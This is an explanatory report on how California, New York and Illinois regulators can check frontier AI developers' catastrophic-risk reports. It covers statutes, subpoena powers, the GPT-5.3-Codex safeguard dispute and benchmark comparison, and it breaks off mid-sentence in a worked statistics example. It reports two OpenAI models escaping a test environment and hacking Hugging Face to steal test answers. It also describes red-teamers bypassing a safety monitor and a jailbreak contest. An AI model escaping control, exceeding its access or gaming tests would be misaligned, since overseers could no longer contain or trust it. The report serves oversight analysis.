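# How state regulators can check and enforce frontier AI developers' catastrophic-risk reports: independent benchmarks, ordered testing and federal coordination

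## The reports and the state offices that receive them

So far, California, New York and Illinois have done most of the regulation of frontier AI in the United States. Each has passed a law on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. The laws require the largest of these companies to assess whether their models could contribute to a disaster, publish or file their findings, and report serious safety incidents to a state office. None of the laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Each company writes and publishes its own safety rules, which it is then legally required to follow.

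Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum issued with her signature, she objected that the act "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original text and replaced it with one much closer to California's. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

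Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It takes effect on the same day as New York's law, though some duties don't begin until January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. So in December 2026, only the California law is in effect.

### Which companies the laws cover

Whether a company is covered depends first on computing power. All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, so a company is covered while its first frontier model is still in training. The wording leaves unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's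 model must count the operations used to train the original.

The second threshold is revenue. A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Including affiliates covers a small laboratory inside a big corporation that would otherwise fall below the threshold. Most of the duties that produce risk information apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with a huge model and revenue of $100 million must still publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it owes the state no framework or risk summaries. The civil penalties for breaking these duties also apply only to large frontier developers, so the start-up's obligations carry no fine of their own.

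New York adds a territorial limit by covering only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. This probably excludes very few models available over the internet. The law also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York for their academic research.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The three legislatures adopted the same definition, almost word for word. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will contribute significantly to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do at least one of the following:

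- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or its user.

The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Property can be intangible, but a fall in share value does not count as a loss.

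This definition is narrower than the phrase "catastrophic risk" might suggest. A chatbot whose bad medical advice injured thousands of people one at a time would not qualify, since there is no single incident and bad advice is not on the list. Under the second item, a billion-dollar cyberattack would qualify if the model carried it out unsupervised, but not if a human hacker directed the model at every step. The definition also covers risk, not only harm, so a developer has to make a judgement before anything has happened, and none of the statutes specifies how probable a "material" risk must be. Two companies could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the same test results showed a catastrophic risk they had to describe.

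### The four documents

The other documents depend on the frontier AI framework, which only large frontier developers write. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets capability thresholds (the levels of dangerous ability at which it applies stronger safeguards), what those safeguards are, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover how the company uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights from theft, and manages the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. The developer publishes the framework on its website, reviews it at least once a year, and publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

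The developer also chooses the thresholds. Under the text of the statutes, a company could set a lax threshold, describe it clearly and comply with it. The company must also describe its approach to using outside assessors, but a framework that described making little use of them would seem to satisfy that duty. A company that fails to follow its own framework, however, violates the law in all three states.

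New York's wording is a little more demanding than California's. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires one that "describes how" the developer "approaches" it. The words "in detail" give New York's officials better grounds than California's for objecting to a vague framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two duties as identical, which is true of the list of subjects but not of the detail required. Illinois does not require a framework until January 1, 2028, and by then every company its law reaches will very likely have one for California anyway.

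A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer must include basics such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may include all this in a longer document, such as the "system card" that AI companies already publish with a new model. Only Illinois asks for the summaries in a machine-readable format, so that outsiders can check claims more easily.

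"Deploy" here means making the model available to a third party, unless that party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving an outside testing firm access to a model therefore doesn't trigger a report, and neither does using the model inside the company, however long or intensive the use.

A large frontier developer must send the state an internal-use summary, which covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its own frontier models. The summary is due every three months by default, and the public does not see it. For a model that the company never releases, it may be the only regular document that reaches a government office. The states differ on how a developer can change the schedule. In California the developer may specify another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing. In New York the developer may request another schedule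 but needs the office's agreement. The relevant Illinois sentence ends with "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", and it is unclear whether this agreement applies to the schedule or only to the written updates.

The duty to summarize *any* assessment of internal use also doesn't require a developer to carry out a particular assessment every quarter. The developer's framework must describe how it assesses internal use, so a developer that did no such assessments would have trouble meeting that requirement. But the developer decides how deep the assessments go and how much of them to include in the summary.

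Of the four reports, only the incident report depends on something going wrong. Frontier developers of any size must file one when they discover a critical safety incident, which the statutes define to include certain deaths and injuries and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it is not certain. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than the AI office. Members of the public can also file incident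 reports.

### Redaction and confidentiality

Frameworks and transparency reports are public, but the developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The developer alone decides what to redact, since the statutes don't require an official's approval and give officials no procedure for contesting a redaction.

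The redaction clauses apply to documents that a developer publishes. Internal-use summaries and incident reports go to the state in confidence, and the statutes contain no similar clause for them. This may make little difference for the internal-use summary, since the developer decides what to leave out of it.

These filings are exempt from each state's public-records law, so a journalist or a rival company cannot obtain them by request. California and Illinois extend the same protection to reports from employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk; New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own. (The act's exemption for internal-use assessments refers to section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. This appears to be a drafting error.) Officials must also restrict access inside the government. In California, only staff with "a specific need to know"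 may see material on internal use.

The public instead gets a yearly summary. Starting on January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's is due by the start of 2029.

California and New York have different rules on passing filings to other parts of government. California officials may send incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. The clause does not mention internal-use summaries, so the Office of Emergency Services has at best implicit authority to give one to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue under the law. New York's rules are broader. The office there may send both incident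 reports and internal-use summaries to other governmental entities, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) goes further and proposes a secure channel between states, using a platform that financial regulators already have.

### The three laws compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
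|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports go to the Attorney General as well |
| Internal-use summary due | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule; the Agency's role in agreeing to it is unclear |
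| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Rulemaking power | Only to designate equivalent federal rules | General power to implement the act; may consider further reporting duties | No general power; the Agency sets the form of the registration statement and designates equivalent federal rules |
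| Audit duty | None | None | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; the office itself for registration failures | Attorney General; the Agency itself for registration failures |

Two of the three receiving offices are emergency-management agencies, which usually handle fires, floods and earthquakes. New York chose a financial regulator. Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has opened registration for large frontier developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire in late September, a little over three months before the law takes effect. On November 17 the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced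 a separate unit to enforce AI law in court.

New York and Illinois, unlike California, also require registration. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its offices and its main owners, and lists three contact people, the first of whom receives the state's inquiries about the law. It contains nothing about risk. Registered developers also share the cost of running the program, so neither office depends wholly on the state budget for its staff.

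The laws differ most on rulemaking. California's receiving office can write regulations only on recognizing federal incident-reporting rules. If its officials find the internal-use summaries too thin to be useful, SB 53 gives them no power to require more detailed ones. New York's office can adopt rules to implement the whole act. It may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements", including information after an incident and delivery of the frameworks to the office, which companies currently only have to publish on their websites. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert on the final text, also highlights the grant of rulemaking authority and describes parts of the act as a marked departure from California's despite the shared definitions. However, "may consider" is cautious wording, and a developer that disliked a new requirement could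 dispute how much the phrase authorizes.

### Trust but verify

In September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, and convened a group of academics to advise on what to do next. That group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025 and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers know far more about their models than any government does, so policy has to start from what they disclose. But companies have reasons to make their products look good, and the working group cited the tobacco industry, which kept evidence of harm from the public for decades. Outsiders therefore need ways to check whether the disclosures are true. The working group suggested independent evaluators with legal protection for good-faith testing, protection from dismissal for employees who speak up, and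 a system for reporting incidents.

SB 53 cites the report in its findings and adopts several of its principles. The working group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as the key instruments of transparency, but the California Legislature's version of that sentence omits third-party evaluations. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which collects the bill's successive versions, includes an earlier draft that would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, with a summary going to the Attorney General. The legislature dropped this requirement before passage.

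Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, has complained that SB 53 contains no systematic way to verify compliance. The text mostly supports this. The only review the statute requires is the Office of Emergency Services' review of incident reports from developers. Nobody has to read the internal-use summaries or compare a transparency report with the framework behind it. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith, and protected employees can report what they know to the Attorney General. However, those provisions work only once somebody has noticed a problem, and they do not require anyone to look for one.

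New York's law has the same weakness on paper, though the power to write rules softens it. Illinois went furthest, as the first state to require independent third-party audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But those audits are more than a year away, and they cover whether a company complies with the law, not whether its model is dangerous. A company can follow its framework fully and still be wrong about what its model can do. For now, the checking falls to small offices that have only summaries written by the developers themselves.

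## What a regulator can ask of a report, and what evidence it can demand

An official who receives one of these reports might want to know whether it is complete, whether the developer followed its own framework, whether the statements in the report are true, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The answers can differ, though people tend to group all four questions under "compliance". For example, a developer could file a complete and honest report showing that it fully followed a weak framework and released a dangerous model.

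### What the statutes let an official ask

Completeness is the easiest to check, because the statutes list what each document must contain. An official can compare the report with the list and check that the company described and justified each redaction. The New York State Senate's text penalizes a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit "a compliant document", so a report that lacks a required summary is a violation even if it arrives on time. But a summary has no minimum length, so two sentences about a month of testing might be enough. Omissions are also hard to spot. The developer must summarize "any assessment" of risk from internal use, but an official who reads about one assessment can't tell whether the company did three others.

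Officials in California can also ask whether a developer followed its framework. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains SB 53's main duties, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. New York's list of violations includes a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. Illinois officials cannot ask about compliance until the framework and audit duties begin in 2028. Auditors there will report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act. If it has not, the auditor must explain each deviation, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The state may therefore never learn of smaller lapses by a developer that passes.

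California and New York have the same ban on materially false or misleading statements. It covers any frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk, and a large frontier developer's statements about its compliance with its framework. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith was a late change to California's bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Because of the exemption, an official has to find out what the company's staff knew when they wrote the report, which the report itself is unlikely to show.

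No provision in these laws lets an official decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The definition of catastrophic risk sets the size of the harm but not a tolerable probability. A framework must describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deployment, but the developer decides what is adequate. The California Legislature came closest in its findings for *California SB 53* (2025), which New York copied. It wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but findings explain why a legislature acted and don't create a duty that an official can enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient".

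An official can approach the question indirectly, by checking whether the developer kept its own promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company now uses to satisfy SB 53, commits it not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless it adds mitigations that reduce the risk. OpenAI must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable. California's Attorney General could ask whether OpenAI wrote that justification and followed its own steps. If it did, SB 53 gives the Attorney General no clear ground for rejecting OpenAI's conclusion that the risk is acceptable.

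### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required.

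The argument was about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its models' most dangerous capabilities. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column includes the line "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", followed by "for large-scale internal deployment". (Misalignment here means that a model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving its overseers.) The line contains no other condition. The column beside it describes two risks. Attackers could use the model to carry out many more cyberattacks, and the model itself could bypass OpenAI's controls. The description of the second risk begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

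OpenAI replied that the condition applied to the safeguards too. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests and internal experts' judgement had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, answered that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, had also said that the line probably required misalignment safeguards at High cybersecurity capability.

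The Midas Project has the better case on the wording alone. The requirement is unconditional, and OpenAI could easily have put a condition in the safeguards column. But OpenAI's account of the requirement's purpose is plausible, because of the two risks in that row, misalignment safeguards mainly address the one that depends on long-range autonomy. A second table in the framework also gives some support to OpenAI's account, because it calls for a misalignment safeguards report in a row specifically about long-range autonomy.

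Nobody seriously disputed that the system card was complete, and the critics took much of their evidence from it. Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends first on how one reads the table, and then on whether the model had long-range autonomy and how widely OpenAI's own staff used it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Staff use matters because the disputed line concerns internal deployment, not public release. If the line did apply, OpenAI would have had trouble showing that it complied, because it wrote that its monitoring of internal use happened after the fact and fell short of what a safeguards report on internal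 risks would need.

The card may also have been misleading. Its introduction states that the High designation was "activating the associated safeguards", which was misleading if those included safeguards OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI's note later in the card is evidence of good faith, but a court would still have to decide whether the company's reading was reasonable. A finding that OpenAI breached or complied with the framework would not show whether the model's risk was acceptable.

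California's Attorney General has not publicly settled any of this. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's side, Gallagher complains that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model ships.

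### How detailed a framework should be

The same argument would be harder to make about a model released today. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. The older Preparedness Framework remains company policy. The new framework's mitigations section promises "appropriate" measures that keep risk at acceptable levels, but it does not link misalignment safeguards to High cybersecurity capability.

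This mattered in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. Several safety experts argued that the models had reached the "Critical" level, at which the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI did not say whether it agreed. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, described that framework as a voluntary commitment, not a legal requirement. The new document defines its top tier of cyber risk in almost the same words as the old Critical level, but its mitigations section contains no promise to halt development.

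OpenAI had a legitimate reason to write a separate document. Its Preparedness Framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, far above SB 53's minimum of more than 50 people or $1 billion. The new framework uses figures close to the statute's. Anthropic also separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them.

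These companies are responding to an incentive in the statutes. A precise promise is easier to break, and a breach is easier to prove, so a cautious lawyer will advise a client to promise less. Precise promises are still useful to anyone checking whether a company kept them. In August 2025 xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher writes, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit didn't apply to coding models. Because xAI had published a number, outsiders could see the problem immediately, although they could still argue about which models the limit covered. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that even OpenAI's more detailed policy does not commit the company to any particular mitigation.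 That policy lets OpenAI's leadership reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that oversees the policy.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November 10 report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California must make early. Its summary warns that these choices will shape how the state manages risk for years. The report supports a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies still write their own rules. For that to work, a framework must be detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the company followed it, and a promise of "appropriate" mitigations is too vague for that.

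Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. But that office can only advise companies on how much detail to give, while New York's office could try to set the level of detail by rule.

### What a summary can show

The Midas Project made its case by comparing two published documents, the system card and the framework. An official could check any report the same way for promised steps that are missing, results that don't fit the conclusion, and claims that have changed since the last model.

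OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes many details a regulator could ask about. The company ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a public test of exploiting flaws in web applications, because of technical problems. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past a monitor that blocks dangerous requests and found six methods that worked on every prompt tested. They tested earlier models, not GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI judged that the difference was unlikely to matter much. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, developed its own general method in about ten hours.

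However, the card doesn't let a reader redo the analysis. It doesn't list the six missing CVE-Bench challenges, so a reader can't tell whether they were the hard ones. On one biology test, the model refused or only partly answered 8.3% of the questions, which lowers its score in the published chart. OpenAI counts such refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so the score behind that decision could be up to 8.3 percentage points higher than the one in the chart. OpenAI also wrote that its monitoring suggested "a low propensity for misalignment", but it didn't say how many sessions it had reviewed or flagged. The card's account of cybersecurity safeguards summarizes a longer internal report, which OpenAI withheld partly because some details could help attackers.

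That document is long and fairly candid, but the law would accept a much shorter one. Summaries of internal-use assessments are even harder to check. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late changes to SB 53 removed these assessments from public disclosure and left only confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services. Officials are therefore the only people outside the company who can compare the summaries with its framework.

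### Demanding the evidence

OpenAI holds the records that could settle much of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. They include the logs of the proxy tests, the Safety Advisory Group's advice, the full safeguards report, a list of the tests run on each model version, and figures on internal use. Emails from early 2025 might show what the drafters of the disputed line meant.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials an express power to demand such records. New York's original bill would have given the Attorney General access to a company's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text instead requires the company to keep the unredacted information for five years, as California's law does, so the information should at least still exist if someone seeks it with a subpoena, a legally binding demand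 for documents or testimony.

California's officials can use much older and broader powers. *Government Code section 11180* allows the head of each state department to investigate subjects under the department's jurisdiction. Under *Government Code section 11181*, the department head may inspect and copy records, issue subpoenas for documents, "tangible things" and witnesses, and send written questions. An investigator could obtain a test log and question under oath the engineer who ran the test. If a witness refuses, the department head can go to court under *Government Code § 11187*, and a witness who then defies the court's order risks punishment for contempt. *Government Code Section 11189* (2011) allows testimony to be taken from people outside the state, also through a court.

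The Attorney General, as head of the state's Department of Justice, can use all of these powers before filing a case. The leading decision is the California Supreme Court's *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). Attorney General Stanley Mosk was investigating the concrete block industry for possible violations of competition law and subpoenaed just over 15 months of documents from a manufacturer called Rocklite. The company did not comply, and a lower court held it and four of its officers in contempt. The state Supreme Court agreed that Mosk could demand the documents without charging anyone. Quoting the US Supreme Court, it wrote that an agency, like a grand jury, may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that the law is not being broken. But Rocklite won because the papers served lacked a required notice telling the recipient that he was being served on the company's behalf.

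So California's Attorney General would not have to prove the Midas Project right before asking OpenAI for its test logs. The Office of Emergency Services is in a weaker position. It could argue that the summaries and incident reports it receives are "subjects under the jurisdiction" of the office, but SB 53 leaves enforcement to the Attorney General, and a developer might contest a subpoena from anyone else. The office could also work with the Attorney General, since Section 11180.5 of the *2007 California Government Code Article 2. Investigations And Hearings* (California Legislature, 2007) lets other agencies, including those of other states and the federal government, help with an investigation at the Attorney General's request.

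### The limits on a demand

California's *Government Code section 11184* requires a department's subpoenas to be consistent with the state and federal constitutions. The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, is a modest obstacle when the state wants a company's records. In *Brovelli* the California Supreme Court held that the agency must have authority to make the inquiry, that the demand must not be too indefinite, and that the information must be reasonably relevant. A demand for everything OpenAI has ever written about safety would probably fail this test, but one for the autonomy tests of GPT-5.3-Codex from a particular three months would very likely pass. A company can't withhold records because they might incriminate it, though an employee who testifies keeps the privilege against self-incrimination.

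Trade secret claims more often delay a demand for records than defeat it. The redaction clauses cover only published documents, so they don't entitle a developer to black out records it gives an investigator. California's Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. Courts often order disclosure and restrict who may see the material. Developers can reasonably worry that a file of working attacks on a model's safeguards would be dangerous if it leaked from a government office. Officials could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive records on the company's premises.

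New York's financial regulator has less certain powers over AI companies. The state's Financial Services Law gives the head of the Department of Financial Services a general power to subpoena witnesses and records, but the legislature wrote it with banks, insurers and other financial firms in mind. The RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law and has no clause extending the subpoena power to AI developers. Registered developers must name a person to receive the office's inquiries, but the act does not expressly require that person to answer them. The office could try to use the developer's disclosure statement to ask for more than names and addresses, because the New York State Senate's text requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". A developer might object that the statement was never meant for risk data.

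New York's Attorney General has a firmer basis for demanding evidence. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law lets the office investigate repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business and issue subpoenas as part of the investigation. A series of misleading reports could qualify, though a single late one might not.

In Illinois, even the audit will not automatically give officials the full evidence. According to Latham & Watkins, the developer keeps the unredacted audit report, and the state's Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General receive a redacted copy. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, which could help officials work out which records to request.

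### The European comparison

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the act requires and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Its AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and a panel of independent scientists can prompt a request by showing that it needs the information for its work. Under the act's timetable, the Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026.

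California's Attorney General can probably obtain much the same records, and can compel sworn testimony, which Article 91 does not provide for. But European officials don't have to argue about whether their power covers AI companies, and they start with more documentation. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as its complete framework for California but, for the EU, as the public summary of a longer document. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, as OpenAI has, agree to give the AI Office the longer version.

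Neither a subpoena nor an Article 91 request can produce evidence that does not exist. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy. Someone would have had to run a new test to get results, and a regulator needs a different power for that.

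## Comparing a developer's results with independent benchmarks

An official who doubts a developer's test results can start by comparing them with scores from other organizations, which test many of the same models and publish some of the results. This takes no new legal power, and none of the three state laws requires or forbids it.

An independent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, built and run by someone other than the developer. For many tests, outsiders do only one of the two. Outsiders built CVE-Bench, but OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.3-Codex, so the result counts as the developer's own evaluation. The US government sometimes runs tests that OpenAI wrote, in which case OpenAI has chosen the questions but doesn't control the set-up.

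In a red-team exercise, people attack a model in any way they can think of and change tactics as they learn. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public red-teaming contests. In one that ended on November 27, 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get past models' safeguards, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These contests are good at finding weaknesses, but their success rates are a poor way to compare models over time because the attackers and attacks change from one contest to the next. Gray Swan turns some of the attacks into fixed benchmarks, which are better for such comparisons.

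A compliance audit, such as the one Illinois will require from 2028, checks the developer's conduct, including whether it ran the tests it promised to run. A developer could pass the audit even if its model scores much higher on an outside test than on the developer's own.

### Setting up a fair comparison

The official first needs a claim specific enough to check: a score, the test it came from, and the capability threshold the developer compared it with. The threshold is often a description rather than a number. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines High cybersecurity capability partly as automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A score can't show that a model meets this definition until someone decides which test and what result would count. If the developer hasn't published that decision, the official has to ask for it.

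The outside test then has to measure the same ability, and "cybersecurity" is too broad a label for this. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) gives scores for several models on two cyber benchmarks. It was published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a research unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. On ExploitBench, where a model builds attacks on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored higher, with 70.5% to Mythos Preview's 65.6%. An official who used only one of these tests could reach the wrong conclusion about a claim based on the other.

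The two results must also come from the same version of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One range, Cooling Tower, was still unsolved after an early round of testing. A newer version of Mythos Preview, under the same product name, then solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI said that later iterations of the same model can "meaningfully change our estimates of frontier capabilities". A transparency report gives the model's name and release date, which may not be enough to identify the version the developer tested.

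Safeguards should be off for some tests and on for others. To measure what the US models could do, CAISI had the filters around them switched off, but it left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models. To measure how well the safeguards worked, it tested the versions that the public gets. A state office that buys ordinary access to a model can test it only with the safeguards on. If the model solves few hacking tasks, the reason may be that it can't do them or that a filter stopped it.

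Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's full ability, through tools, prompts, repeated attempts or extra training. Small choices in elicitation can change a model's scores. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 5-10% lower on mathematics tests when CAISI left out a short prompt the company recommends. CAISI also notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known programming test, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and computing budget.

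The outside tester should begin by reproducing a result that nobody disputes. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out errors in its set-up before relying on its new results. The tester should also save full transcripts and choose the tests in advance. An office that compares 20 honest scores with outside results will find, on average, one difference that looks statistically significant by chance.

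CAISI's report also contains a comparison of the kind a state might make. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two Anthropic models. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best coding model with publicly downloadable weights. But on a software test that CAISI had written itself, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI printed the company's claim beside its own finding and did not accuse anyone of lying. (Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, so the main duties in the state laws wouldn't apply to it.)

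### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer sets its capability threshold at solving 35% of the tasks in a large pool of cyber challenges. It draws 60 tasks at random, its model solves 12 of them (20%), and it reports that the model is below the threshold. An outside tester draws another 60 tasks from the same pool and runs the same version of the model, which solves 27 (45%).

The gap is 25 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one random draw of tasks to another, is

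√(0.20 × 0.80 / 60 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 60) ≈ 0.082, or 8.2 points.

A 95% confidence interval for the gap extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 9 to 41 points. Zero is well outside that range, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the two tests probably differed in some way.

Whether the model crosses the threshold is a separate question that depends only on the tester's result. The Wilson method, which works well for percentages from small samples, gives an interval of about 33% to 58% around the tester's 45%. That range includes the 35% threshold, so the result does not establish that the model crosses it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 35% would solve 27 or more of 60 tasks about 7% of the time. The developer's own interval, about 12% to 32%, is entirely below the threshold.

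A larger test could settle the matter. With a score of 45%, the simplest formula puts the lower end of the interval above 35% once the number of tasks reaches

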